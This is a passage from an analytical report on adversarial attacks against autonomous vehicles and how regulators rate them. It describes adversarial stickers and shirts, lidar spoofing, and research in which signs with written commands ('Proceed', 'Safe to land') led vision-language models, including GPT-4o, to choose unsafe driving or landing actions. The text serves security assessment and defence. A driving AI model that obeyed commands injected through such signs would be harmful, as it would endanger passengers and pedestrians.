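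The 71 percent figure is misleading because it averages over nine distance bands, including those beyond 20 metres, where the detector missed the stickered sign almost every time but also missed the unaltered one. Between 5 and 15 metres, where it could normally detect a stop sign, it still found the stickered one in 76 to 90 percent of frames.

The researchers then redesigned the patterns to work best between the point where the detector first finds the sign and the point where the car must brake, since detection on that stretch determines whether the car stops. They did the same with a printed T-shirt that hides its wearer from the detector. The table gives the results for YOLOv5, the newest detector they attacked.

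| Share of simulated runs in which the car failed to stop | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, original pattern | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stop sign, redesigned pattern | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Pedestrian, original shirt | 0% | 10% | 60% |
| Pedestrian, redesigned shirt | 70% | 80% | 90% |

The attacks work better at higher speeds because a faster car must start braking further away, where the sign or the person covers fewer pixels and is easier to hide. At 35 mph the car needs about 20 metres to brake. Between 20 and 35 metres, it failed to detect the redesigned sign in roughly 98 percent of frames. At 25 mph the car could still detect the sign in time, and even the 10 percent required an extra adjustment to the pattern.

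The pedestrian results also limit what one can conclude from the harmless stop signs. Across three detectors and three speeds, the original shirt already led to a collision in 47 percent of runs on average, and the redesigned shirt did so in 82 percent.

The simulated car relied only on its camera to detect the sign, which makes the attack easier than it would be on many robotaxis. But the simulator also made the attack harder by dropping detections at random, frame by frame, whereas a real detector tends to miss the same object many times in a row. The original patterns might therefore have made a real car lose track of the sign more often than they did in the simulation.

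Commercial cars can store a detection for much longer than a tracker does. In the rooftop tests, Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for as little as one second and then hid it. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory a minute later, and deleted it only after driving past the place where it had stood.

A memory like this makes signs hard to hide and easy to fake. Suppose a car gets *m* chances to memorise a sign on its approach, and an attack succeeds at each with probability *f*, independently of the others. An attacker hiding a real sign has to succeed every time, which has probability *f*ᵐ, while one planting a fake sign needs to succeed only once, which has probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ. With five chances and *f* at 50 percent, hiding works 3 percent of the time and faking works 97 percent of the time. When the researchers applied this reasoning to three hiding attacks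 whose designers had full access to the detector, the success rates fell from 87, 57 and 48 percent to 45, 7 and 5 percent.

However, this memory cannot fully explain why the attacks on commercial cars failed. The one car without it withstood all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, and the car that two attacks fooled every time had it.

If a robotaxi's map contains a stop sign, a hiding attack on that sign fails because the car stops whether or not the camera detects it. A map helps less against a fake sign, because the car must also obey temporary signs at roadworks, which no map contains. End-to-end systems that depend less on detailed maps have less of this protection.

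Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, gives little protection against the attack on the sign. Lidar can confirm that there is a board on a pole, but the attacker has not changed the board's shape. Fusion helps much more with a pedestrian in a printed shirt, because laser pulses still bounce off her. The system will miss her only if the software favors the camera when the two sensors conflict, or if the attacker defeats the lidar as well.

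Even if all these protections fail and the car drives past the sign at 30 mph, it can still detect crossing traffic and brake, as Ismail (2026) points out in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*. If a car crosses every 30 seconds on average and would be in the way for two of those seconds, about one pass in 15 leads to a conflict. If emergency braking resolves nine conflicts in ten, about one pass in 150 ends in a crash. An attack that always succeeds against the detector, the tracker and the planner would then cause a crash less than 1 percent of the time. But because the sticker stays on the sign, it would cause an average of about one crash a day at a junction that the fleet passes 150 times a day, until somebody notices.

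### Lasers, mirrors and projectors

A lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of its laser pulses. An attacker can aim stronger pulses at it to mask the real reflections, so that it misses an object, or time them so that it detects an object that isn't there.

Until recently, researchers had demonstrated lidar spoofing only on stationary or very slow targets. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented in 2025 by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, describes a roadside device they built that finds a lidar from 110 metres away and keeps its lasers on it as the vehicle approaches. They tested it on a private road, where a car with a lidar on its roof drove towards a pedestrian standing two metres beside the lane. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian from the detection software in at least 96 percent of cases until the car was 20 metres away,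 which is the braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. The device had to hold its aim for three seconds as the car went from 70 metres away to 20.

Some newer lidars vary the intervals between their pulses to recognise their own echoes. The researchers adapted the attack, and against one such lidar it hid the pedestrian every time at distances beyond 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres the rate dropped to 50 percent. The software missed him about half the time at that range even without an attack, so the lasers may have had very little effect.

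No self-driving software controlled the car in these high-speed tests. To include it, the researchers ran the open-source Autoware.ai on a small vehicle that used lidar to detect obstacles. The vehicle drove at 5 km/h toward an inflatable car the size of an SUV. It stopped seven metres short without the attack, but drove into the inflatable car under attack. In another test, at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a wall that existed only in its lidar data and remained stopped for as long as the attack lasted.

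The crash shows that an error caused by a laser can lead to a collision. It doesn't show how often this would happen at city speeds, or to a car whose cameras and radar also register the obstacle. The review *SoK* (2025) describes the same sequence in theory and says it requires the lidar to dominate the sensor fusion and the object to stay hidden almost continuously while the car is close to it. Making a car stop for an obstacle that isn't there is easier, because a false wall that appears in only a few frames may be enough to cause hard braking.

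Attackers can also fool a lidar without electronics. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used flat mirrors to redirect a lidar's beams, so that it missed real objects or detected objects that weren't there. The attacks disrupted object detection in Autoware and triggered hazardous driving. The researchers used the CARLA driving simulator to repeat them safely. Cameras can be fooled too. The survey *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes an experiment in which a car's camera system accepted projected traffic signs as real.

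An end-to-end system may have no separate tracker or fusion program in which an assessor could follow the error. Its network may or may not have learned to remember signs and compare sensors, and the only way to find out is to attack the whole system while it drives. Much of the earlier work on such systems did not do this. *AD²* (2026) lists studies that measured how far the steering deviated on an empty road, or how far the planned path moved on recorded data. Its own tests put end-to-end systems in simulated traffic, disturbed their cameras at every step or at intervals, and measured traffic violations and the share of the route completed.

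### Signs for a driving model to read

A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in text. Developers have begun to use such models for driving because they can reason about unusual scenes. The models can also read, so an attacker can target them with written words. Unlike a sticker pattern, this attack uses an ability that the developers wanted the model to have.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this on DriveLM, a research system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about the scene and then asks it for a driving decision. They placed signs with short commands in street images and used a search program to choose the wording and appearance. The attacker can send the model test images and knows its general instructions, but cannot access its weights. The researchers also printed signs for a small robot car that faced another vehicle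 and should have stopped. The table shows how often two models gave the attacker's chosen answer, with and without a sign.

| | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New street images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the vehicle ahead | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside it | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

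The sign accounted for nearly all of GPT-4o's wrong answers. InternVL, a smaller open model, gave the attacker's answer for a third of the street images even with no sign present, so the sign raised that rate by only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o was easier to mislead, and the researchers suggest that its better text recognition is the reason.

In one of the robot tests, GPT-4o identified that moving forward could cause a collision but still selected that action, citing the sign as an indication that it was safe. Commands in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders might not understand what the sign was for. One sign reading "Proceed" failed in one set of colours and worked in another. This sensitivity to small details makes it hard for a developer to predict which signs are dangerous.

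These figures count the models' answers to images, not collisions. The only closed-loop test, in which each decision changed what the model saw next, used a simulated drone. The drone normally landed on a clear roof rather than a cluttered one, but a sign reading "Safe to land" diverted it to the cluttered roof in 92 percent of runs. GPT-4o and InternVL were general-purpose models with no special training for driving.

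Ismail, reporting on the research, thinks the findings do not necessarily mean that existing self-driving vehicles are in danger, but warns that the risk grows as companies rely more on such models. He is concerned that text can directly affect the driving decision. A car that misses a hidden stop sign can still brake for cross traffic, but a model that obeys a written command may drive on even though it has detected people in front of it. Waymo's cars already use such a model, but the experiments cannot show whether a written sign could lead to a dangerous trajectory that the car's trajectory-checking layer fails to reject.

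Researchers are now starting to attack models that drive by themselves. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) attacks several camera-only systems with printed patterns during simulated driving. Vision-language-action models output driving actions directly, and *ReasonBreak* (2026) examines those that reason before they act.

### People who get in the way

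The attacks that robotaxis have met on the street are much cruder. Anyone can stop a robotaxi by standing close to it, because it will not drive into a person. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) describes how a man in San Francisco blocked a Waymo car in January 2026 and punched its windows for six minutes, with three people inside. Waymo's support staff told the passengers to stay in the car and did not take remote control of it. The car drove off by itself once the man stepped far enough away. In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded another Waymo car and tried to open its doors. During protests there in June 2025, people set several of the company's cars on fire.

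Others test self-driving cars for fun. Herger (2026) recalls in *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot* that Kyle Vogt, the founder of Cruise, had collected a series of videos of people jumping in front of them.

In the San Francisco case, the software worked as intended, and the man exploited its caution without knowing anything about neural networks. SFist asks whether the car should have tried to get away even at the risk of hitting him. Developers could make the cars more assertive, but the cars would then also be more assertive toward a confused pedestrian or a child who has stopped in front of them. People who jump in front of a car endanger themselves more than the passengers. If someone jumps out within the car's stopping distance, no driver could avoid hitting them.

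A hostile driver can also deliberately cut in so close that even the careful driver in the UN's motorway model would crash. Cutting in counts as an attack on the learned system when a careful human would have coped but the software does not, for example because its prediction module incorrectly predicts an unusual manoeuvre. Developers search for such manoeuvres in simulation, mainly to train the software on them.

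### Whether the threat is realistic

Sceptics can point out that the people in these street incidents used their bodies, fists and fire, without needing a computed pattern or a laser. Someone who wants to cause a crash can steal a stop sign, which also works on human drivers. Sato and colleagues concede that their device is costly and mention throwing rocks as an alternative. They add that robotaxi companies may have countermeasures they don't know about. When Wang's group tried published attacks on commercially sold cars, nearly all the attacks failed.

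The apparent absence of crashes caused by adversarial patterns is weaker evidence than it looks, because such a crash would be hard to recognise. The data recorder would show that the car had registered a pedestrian too late, which also happens without an attack, and the attacker could have removed the sticker before investigators arrived. Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker takes the sign away afterwards.

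The strongest reason for an attacker to choose an adversarial pattern over cheaper sabotage is that a pattern that works on one robotaxi probably works on every other car with the same software, whereas a rock damages only one car. A few stickers on a stop sign also look like ordinary vandalism, so people are less likely to report them than a missing sign, which endangers every driver. Sato and colleagues suggest that attackers may also want to damage the reputation of self-driving services. A strange failure that only a machine would make would serve that purpose better than a broken windscreen.

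The rooftop tests support this reply only within a single model of car, because the two attacks that always worked on one car did nothing to the other car that recognises stop signs. A city with several robotaxi companies would be less exposed to a single pattern than a city with only one company. But one company's fleet lacks that variety, and as developers replace separate programs with larger networks, an attacker has fewer independent checks to get past.

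On present evidence, stopping a self-driving car is much easier than making it crash. A person standing in front of the car can stop it, as can a phantom wall, and fake signs may also work. The experiments that ended in collisions were in simulation or at 5 km/h, against research software, and none attacked a robotaxi company's complete system. Published success rates against detectors greatly overstate the chance of a crash for a car with a detailed map and several kinds of sensor. They may overstate it less for a car that relies on cameras and a single network.

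An assessor should be just as careful when interpreting failed attacks. In the 2023 simulations, the original stop sign pattern for YOLOv5 never made the car run the sign at 35 mph, but the redesigned pattern did so in all ten runs with the same car and software.

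## Rating deliberate attacks for approval

If an attack makes a simulated car run a stop sign in ten out of ten trials, the car clearly has a weakness, but an approval authority still has to decide whether it should keep the car off the road. That depends on who could carry out the attack, how much effort it takes and how much harm it does. In countries that apply UN Regulations, the authority decides this under UN Regulation No. 155, the rule on vehicle cybersecurity. The US does not apply it, so a robotaxi that operates only there needs no such approval.

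### Two approvals under Regulation No. 155

*UN Regulation No. 155*, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2025), covers nearly every road vehicle with at least one electronic control unit (ECU), a computer that runs one or more of the vehicle's functions. The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, its procedures for finding, rating and treating risks from development until the last vehicle of the type is off the road. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can withdraw it sooner.

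Each vehicle type then needs its own approval. The manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, take proportionate measures against the risks it finds, and test whether those measures work. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the manufacturer rated high. If the manufacturer rates the risk of an attack too low, the authority is therefore less likely to test for it.

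After approval, the manufacturer must report at least once a year on new attacks and confirm that its measures are still effective. It must also notify the authority of any change to the vehicle type that affects cybersecurity. Retraining the pedestrian detector could be such a change, since it can alter which patterns fool the network.

The regulation does not prescribe a method for rating risks. The UK approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, says in its guidance *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the regulation's requirements correspond closely to the standard ISO/SAE 21434. Before granting their first approval, authorities must tell each other which methods and criteria they use. Italy's methods and criteria are in the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022), which has separate procedures for the company's certificate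 and the vehicle's approval.

### Rating an altered stop sign

*Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) lists the steps of the standard's threat analysis. The analyst identifies what needs protection, describes how an attacker could compromise it, rates the harm and the ease of the attack, combines the ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, and decides what to do about it. For example, a robotaxi company could use this method to assess the risk from stickers that hide a stop sign from its cars' cameras.

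The analyst first decides what the attack compromises. The camera image is a poor choice because it shows the stickered sign accurately. The analyst can instead choose the detector's output and treat the attack as a violation of that output's integrity. Pavlitska and colleagues did this for an attack in which a sticker on a vehicle makes a network's output show an empty road.

The analyst then rates the impact as negligible, moderate, major or severe. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that the safety rating has to come from ISO 26262's severity scale. If the car runs the sign and hits another car from the side at 30 mph, people can die, so the impact is severe. But the rating depends on which outcome the analyst describes. In the earlier example of a stickered junction, only about one pass in 150 ended in a crash. Neither rating accounts for that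 frequency, because the impact rating covers how bad the crash is and the feasibility rating covers how hard the attack is.

The standard gives three example methods for rating an attack's feasibility. The most detailed adds up points for five factors, and fewer points mean an easier attack. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reproduces the standard's tables for converting ratings into feasibility and risk levels. A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The table below applies the standard's example points to three ways of obtaining the pattern.

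| Factor | What the analyst must judge | Computed on a public detector | Computed on a stolen copy of the car's network | Downloaded, known to work on this car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | How long it takes to develop a pattern | up to a month: 4 | up to a month: 4 | up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Whether published code can replace training | proficient: 3 | expert: 6 | layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the system | Whether the attacker needs the weights | public: 0 | strictly confidential: 11 | public: 0 |
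| Window of opportunity | How easily someone can reach the sign unseen | easy: 1 | easy: 1 | easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Whether a printer and a computer are enough | standard: 0 | standard: 0 | standard: 0 |
| Total | | 8 | 22 | 1 |
| Feasibility | | high | low | high |
| Risk value at severe impact | | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Small disagreements can change the risk value. An analyst who thinks the first attack requires an expert and a car to test on would add seven points, making its feasibility medium and its risk value 4.

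If several paths lead to the same harm, the standard's example uses the easiest one. The risk value would therefore be 5, provided that a pattern computed on a public detector works on this car. In the rooftop tests, nearly all such attacks on commercial cars failed. The points measure effort but not the chance of success, so the analyst has to judge whether the path exists. If the company has tried such patterns on its own car and all of them failed, the analyst might remove that path, leaving the one that uses the stolen network and a risk value of 3. If someone then posts a working pattern online, the risk value rises to 5 even though the car hasn't changed.

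*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) rates an attack path by its hardest step. For the stickers, that step is computing the pattern, which only the first attacker has to do.

The rating also depends on the method. Another example in the standard considers only how far the attacker is from the system, and gives remote attacks the highest rating. If the analyst classes stickers as a physical attack, feasibility is very low and the risk value drops to 2. But the attacker touches only the sign and never has to go near the car, which is a reason to rate feasibility higher. Pavlitska and colleagues rated the feasibility of their sticker attack as medium because it "needs physical proximity", and the overall risk as high. An analyst could therefore defend any risk value from 2 to 5 for the same sticker.

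The company can then avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk. It could avoid the risk by keeping its cars away from junctions with stop signs, or share it with an insurer. Retaining a risk with a value of 5 would be hard to defend, because Regulation No. 155 requires the manufacturer to protect against the risks it has identified. The company could reduce the risk by storing every stop sign in the map or training the network on altered signs.

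Suppose the company chooses training, and the analyst estimates that an attacker now needs up to six months instead of one. The points for time rise from 4 to 17, the total rises from 8 to 21, and the risk value falls from 5 to 3. The best evidence for the 13-point increase would be how long skilled testers took to find a new pattern that works. The company can present this reasoning in a cybersecurity case, which *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) describes as the argument, with supporting documents, for a component's cybersecurity.

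### An attack that each team can leave to the other

It is less clear whether a company has to do this rating at all. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but here every part of the car works as designed. ISO 21448 fits the technical problem well, since the detector has a functional insufficiency and the stickers are its triggering condition. However, its scope includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats. The safety team is therefore responsible for dirty or faded signs, but may not be responsible for signs that someone has altered to fool the network.

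ISO/SAE 21434 covers the cybersecurity of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, including their components and interfaces. The security team can include the stickers by treating the detector's output as something to protect. It can also argue against including them because nobody has broken into a computer, altered a message or tampered with a sensor.

Regulation No. 155 is similarly ambiguous. It defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and its annex of threats does not list altered road signs. The nearest entries are interference with "short range wireless systems or sensors" and manipulation of the information that a sensor collects, for which the annex gives the example of a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. The annex prescribes security controls on systems with remote access and measures against unauthorised access.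 Neither helps against an altered sign, because the attacker needs no access to the car. The annex also lists accepting information from an untrusted source, but its remedy is to verify that messages are authentic, which doesn't work for a stop sign because it carries no digital signature. The annex makes a more useful suggestion, comparing data from different sources, but lists it under attempts to evade monitoring systems.

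However, the regulation also requires manufacturers to consider "any other relevant risk" and to find another suitable measure if the listed one is insufficient. An authority can therefore insist that the assessment cover altered signs, but its position is weaker than with a listed threat. Failure to consider a listed threat is an explicit reason to refuse approval under the regulation. For an altered sign, the authority and the manufacturer would have to argue about what "exhaustive" means.

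Pavlitska and colleagues say that both ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 cover robustness, and they note that UL 4600, the standard for safety cases, explicitly identifies adversarial vulnerabilities. The standards therefore do not prevent either the safety team or the security team from assessing the attack, but each team may regard it as the other's job.

A 2026 proposal for the guidance on the UN's ADS rules could widen this gap by changing which cybersecurity problems a manufacturer must report after release. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it replaces the trigger "Safety-relevant ECU compromised" with any cybersecurity threat identified to such a unit, and deletes the trigger "ADS control channel manipulated". The first change makes reporting stricter, since a manufacturer would have to report a threat before anyone had exploited it. But both the old and the new wording refer to the ECU, which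 is an onboard computer. A company that discovered a printed pattern that hides pedestrians from its cars could argue that the pattern threatens pedestrians and leaves the ECU unharmed. It would still have to report a resulting crash as a safety event, but only after someone had been hit.

### Why past attacks do not give a rate

Naming altered signs in every standard would not fix a more basic mismatch between how safety targets and attack risks are defined. Safety targets are frequencies, such as 10⁻⁸ dangerous hardware failures per hour, but Regulation No. 155 defines risk as the "potential" that a threat will exploit a vulnerability and cause harm, with no frequency specified.

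Let *x* be one appearance of a stop sign, including its dirt, stickers, lighting and angle. Let *p*(*x*) be how often that appearance occurs in traffic and *f*(*x*) the probability that the detector misses it. A safety target limits the average miss rate, Σ *p*(*x*)*f*(*x*). An attacker chooses *x*, so the miss rate under attack is the maximum of *f*(*x*) over the appearances the attacker can find and produce.

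A detector can miss far more signs under attack than by chance. Suppose a fleet passes a million stop signs a day and misses one in a billion by chance, or one every 1,000 days. An attacker then finds an appearance that the detector always misses and prints it on stickers for ten signs, each of which the fleet passes 100 times a day. The fleet now misses 1,000 signs a day, a million times as many as before. If the developer had halved the number of appearances that fool the detector, chance misses would have halved too, but the attacker could still have caused 1,000 misses a day with any one of those that remained.

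Counts of past attacks do not reliably predict future ones, because others copy a pattern that works, and a good defence may lead attackers to look for another weakness.

### Three ways to combine attacks with safety targets

A developer can limit the claim to attackers with stated abilities, such as those who can cover at most a tenth of a sign and have no copy of the network. The maximum of *f*(*x*) over the attacks available to them then has a definite value, which testers can try to find. A company can use the points in ISO/SAE 21434 as a rough limit of this kind, for example by claiming that its car withstands every attack rated below 20 points.

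Real attackers can ignore the limit. The signs with written commands that misled driving models were new objects in the scene, so a limit on stickers would not cover them. Testing can also miss the worst attack within the limit, as the redesigned stop sign pattern showed. A mathematical proof could rule out a missed attack, but only within the limit.

The company could instead assume that the attack has worked and make a claim about what the car does next. It could stage 300 approaches to a junction with crossing traffic, with the stop sign deleted from the detector's output. If there are no collisions, the 3/*n* rule gives 95 percent confidence that the collision rate in such approaches is below 1 percent. This result applies to stickers, snow and a stolen sign, so the safety and security teams can share it. It holds only if the staged traffic resembles real traffic and the attacker does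 nothing else, such as hiding the crossing car.

Such conditional figures can also be used for a stress test. Based on its published record, Waymo's fleet had about 11 injury crashes a month in early 2026. Suppose someone found a sticker that always worked on its cars, and one stickered sign caused a crash a day, as in the earlier example. Even if every crash injured somebody, the sign would have to stay up for 11 days to double the fleet's monthly total. If the company noticed it within a day, the increase would be about 9 percent. With ten such signs, the total would almost double in a day. The calculation does not predict how many signs people will alter, but it can help an authority decide what counts as a response "within a reasonable timeframe", which Regulation No. 155 requires.

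This approach works for stop signs because a car that misses one can still brake for traffic. If an attack hides a pedestrian from every sensor, the car has no such fallback, and the company must again argue about how difficult the attack is to carry out.

Pavlitska and colleagues propose combining the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434 in a common assessment. Engineers describe the perception system once and then derive both hazards and threats from each known weakness of neural networks. If a network handles unfamiliar objects badly, for example, the hazard is that the car comes across one by chance, and the threat is that someone puts one in front of the car. The remedies for the attack, more varied training data and software that detects unfamiliar inputs, would help in both cases.

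A shared procedure makes it harder for either team to overlook the problem, but it still produces an ASIL and a security risk level, which have no common scale. The researchers' own ratings show how easily safety and security reasoning get mixed up. They rate the feasibility of the attack with an unfamiliar object as medium because it is a "rare input". Rarity limits how often a car meets the object by chance, but an attacker can bring one.

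Of the three approaches, the conditional claim gives an assessor the most usable number, but only for attacks that leave the car another way to avoid a crash. For other attacks, the assessor has to assume a limit on the attacker's ability and keep checking whether that limit is still realistic.

### The UN's reference document on AI

Approval authorities have little official guidance on this. In March 2025, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations set up an informal working group on AI, as the UK and Germany had proposed. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, the two countries argued that manufacturers were presenting vehicles in which AI performs safety-critical functions, and that authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing how companies develop them. The EU's representative insisted that the group's work should not prejudge whether binding requirements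 are needed. A year later, Sweden's representative said that someone would eventually have to clarify how authorities should assess AI.

The group is writing a reference document on AI in regulated safety systems. The first consolidated draft, dated 12 May 2026 and described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists risks at each stage of development and use, including lack of robustness and poisoned training data. It also gives examples of how to manage these risks.

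Before the group met in London in June, members disagreed about what the list should contain. On 1 June, France supported keeping "adversarial input manipulation" as risk 6.1, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which implies that its removal was under discussion. The published summaries do not identify who wanted it removed. The carmakers' and suppliers' associations, OICA and CLEPA, proposed other deletions the next day, but the summary of their comments does not mention risk 6.1. Canada wanted to add risks, including a lack of resilience.

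Regulation No. 155's list does not include altered road signs, so if the entry were removed, an authority might find the attack in neither document. One could still argue for removing it because the regulation already deals with attackers. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises the version that went to the World Forum later in June without indicating whether the entry remained.

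That version was unfinished, and the World Forum gave the group another year. The formal document is due at the June 2027 session, and working documents must arrive 12 weeks in advance, so the group has to finish around the end of March. In July it discussed a proposal to replace the risk-by-risk account of management practices with a discussion of recurring themes and move the detailed table to an annex (GlobalAutoRegs). Anyone who wants to change the section on risks must now submit a written request, which the group considers in plenary (GlobalAutoRegs). The next sessions are in Tokyo in late October, online in November and in Washington in January.

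The reference document will not bind manufacturers, but it could greatly help an authority that has to defend a demand for attack tests, because the authority could cite an internationally agreed list.

### How the EU AI Act reaches vehicles

Unlike the vehicle rules, Article 15 of the EU AI Act explicitly requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and the attacks it names include inputs designed to make a model err. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes robustness to such attacks from natural robustness, which concerns changes not meant as attacks, such as a hospital's switch to a new X-ray machine.

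However, Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. The Act treats products with their own approval systems separately, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, kept that arrangement when it amended the Act. For high-risk AI in cars, only the rule that classifies it as high-risk, a new article on real-world testing and the Act's final provisions apply in full.

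The duty reaches vehicles through one of those final provisions. The European Commission's *Article 109* reproduces an amendment to *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), the EU's vehicle safety law. When the Commission adopts detailed rules for automated vehicles under that law, it must take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems for any AI that serves as a safety component. The Commission could therefore use the EU's approval rules to require ADSs to resist adversarial inputs. It could decide how strict to make that requirement, because it only has to take the AI Act's requirements into account.

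The 2026 amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used solely for convenience or non-safety aspects of automation. AI whose failure would endanger people still counts, so a learned controller that steers and brakes remains a safety component. The new article on testing lets member states allow trials on real roads to check whether a system meets requirements such as those in Article 15, so a carmaker could test its system against those requirements before they apply to it.

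According to the amending regulation's preamble, the laws for these products will incorporate such requirements "in due course". The regulation moved machinery into the same category as vehicles and requires the corresponding rules for machinery to apply by 2 August 2028, but it sets no date for cars. Meanwhile, an EU authority that wants evidence about altered signs has to ask for it under Regulation No. 155 or the general requirement that an ADS pose no unreasonable risk.

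## Training a controller to resist attacks

If a robotaxi company discovers that certain stickers keep its network from recognizing a stop sign, it can photograph more signs with those stickers, add the pictures to its training data and retrain the network. This helps against that sticker pattern, but an attacker can then compute a new one. Adversarial training automates this process. While the network learns, software keeps searching for small changes to the inputs that fool it, and the network trains on the altered inputs.

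### One training step

Ordinary training seeks the weights with the lowest average error on the training data. Adversarial training seeks the weights with the lowest average error after an attacker has changed every input in the most harmful way allowed. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, describe this as a min-max problem:

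min over θ of (1/*n*) Σᵢ [ max over ‖μᵢ‖ ≤ ε of *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ + μᵢ, θ), *y*ᵢ) ]

- *x*ᵢ is a training image and *y*ᵢ its correct label. There are *n* such pairs.
- θ stands for the network's weights, and *f* is the network's output for an image, given those weights.
- *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the correct label.
- μᵢ is the attacker's change to the image. ‖μᵢ‖ is its size, often measured as the largest change to any single brightness value, and ε is the limit on that size.

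The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's task, and the minimum outside is the developer's. Suppose an image shows a child half hidden between queuing cars, with the label "pedestrian", and ε is 8 steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255. One training step then goes as follows:

1. The network processes the image. The software computes the loss and how it would change with each brightness value.
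2. The software moves every value by 8 steps in whichever direction raises the loss. In symbols, μ = ε × sign(∂*L*/∂*x*).
3. The network processes the altered image, which keeps the label "pedestrian". The software computes how the loss would change with each weight.
4. The software adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The weights have now changed, so the software computes a new attack for the next image. A stronger attack splits the jump in step 2 into *k* smaller moves and recalculates the directions after each one. Training then takes about *k* + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, so developers often settle for a quick attack.

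### Why resistance costs accuracy

Suppose a detector can recognise pedestrians by their outline, which is right 90 percent of the time, or by 101 faint textures, each right only 62 percent of the time. If the textures' errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right about 99 percent of the time, so ordinary training teaches the detector to use the textures. But a small change to the pixels can make every texture indicate the wrong answer while leaving the outline intact. Under this attack, the vote is always wrong, while the outline is still right 90 percent of the time. Adversarial training therefore teaches the detector to use the outline, which raises its error rate on ordinary images from about 1 percent to 10 percent.

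Real networks do not divide their cues so neatly, and researchers disagree about whether the loss of accuracy is inevitable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which the loss is inherent and later work in which researchers argue that better training can reconcile accuracy with robustness.

### Three ways to disturb a controller

A controller's decision changes where the car is and what its sensors pick up next, whereas an image classifier's answer has no effect on the next image. An adversary can therefore build up a dangerous situation over several seconds. Developers often train controllers with rewards, which swaps the minimum and maximum in the formula. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) write it as the maximum, over the controller's weights, of the minimum, over the adversary's weights, of the total reward the controller can expect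 from a drive.

The adversary can interfere in three places:

- It can disturb the observations, for example by altering the camera image or reporting a false distance to the car ahead.
- It can disturb the dynamics, so that the car turns or brakes more or less than the controller commanded. Wind, worn tyres and errors in a simulator have similar effects.
- It can control an opposing agent, such as another car whose driver gets a reward for causing a collision.

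Training a controller with unreliable steering teaches it nothing about hostile drivers, so an assessor needs to know which of the two the developer used in training.

*Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) studies an adversary that disturbs a car's dynamics. The simulated car had ten seconds to keep its lane or change to another on an empty, straight road. The adversary could alter the steering by up to 4 degrees and the acceleration by up to 0.6 metres per second squared, each a fifth of the car's own limit. The researchers compared four hardened controllers with an ordinary one over 500 drives per test, and counted leaving the road as a collision.

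Most of the controllers trained to resist attacks were less safe and less efficient than the ordinary one. An adversary that gains whatever the controller loses nearly always pushes as hard as it can. Early in training, the controller cannot recover from such pushes, so it learns little or becomes too cautious. Later, it may adapt to constant maximum pushes and handle other disturbances badly.

One variant did improve safety but was slightly less efficient. Its adversary received a bonus for staying below the maximum, and each side trained against the average of the other's past behaviour. This controller also did well when the researchers changed the car's steering response and axle distances, although they had not yet tried it on their test vehicle.

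### Learning from hostile drivers

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, trained an adversary against a small network that controlled the accelerator and brake of a simulated car on a motorway. The network's inputs were the car's speed, its speed relative to the car ahead and the gap between them. It had learned to keep a two-second gap by imitating the simulator's built-in driver. The adversary drove the car ahead and earned more reward as the gap shrank. The researchers limited the adversary's speed and braking so that the following car could always avoid a collision.

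After hardening the controller, they trained new adversaries against it for 2,500 episodes of up to five minutes each and counted the collisions.

| Training of the following car | Average collisions with new adversaries | Collisions in ordinary driving | Average gap in ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 800 | 0 | 2.0 s |
| One fixed adversary | 0 | 0 | 21.1 s |
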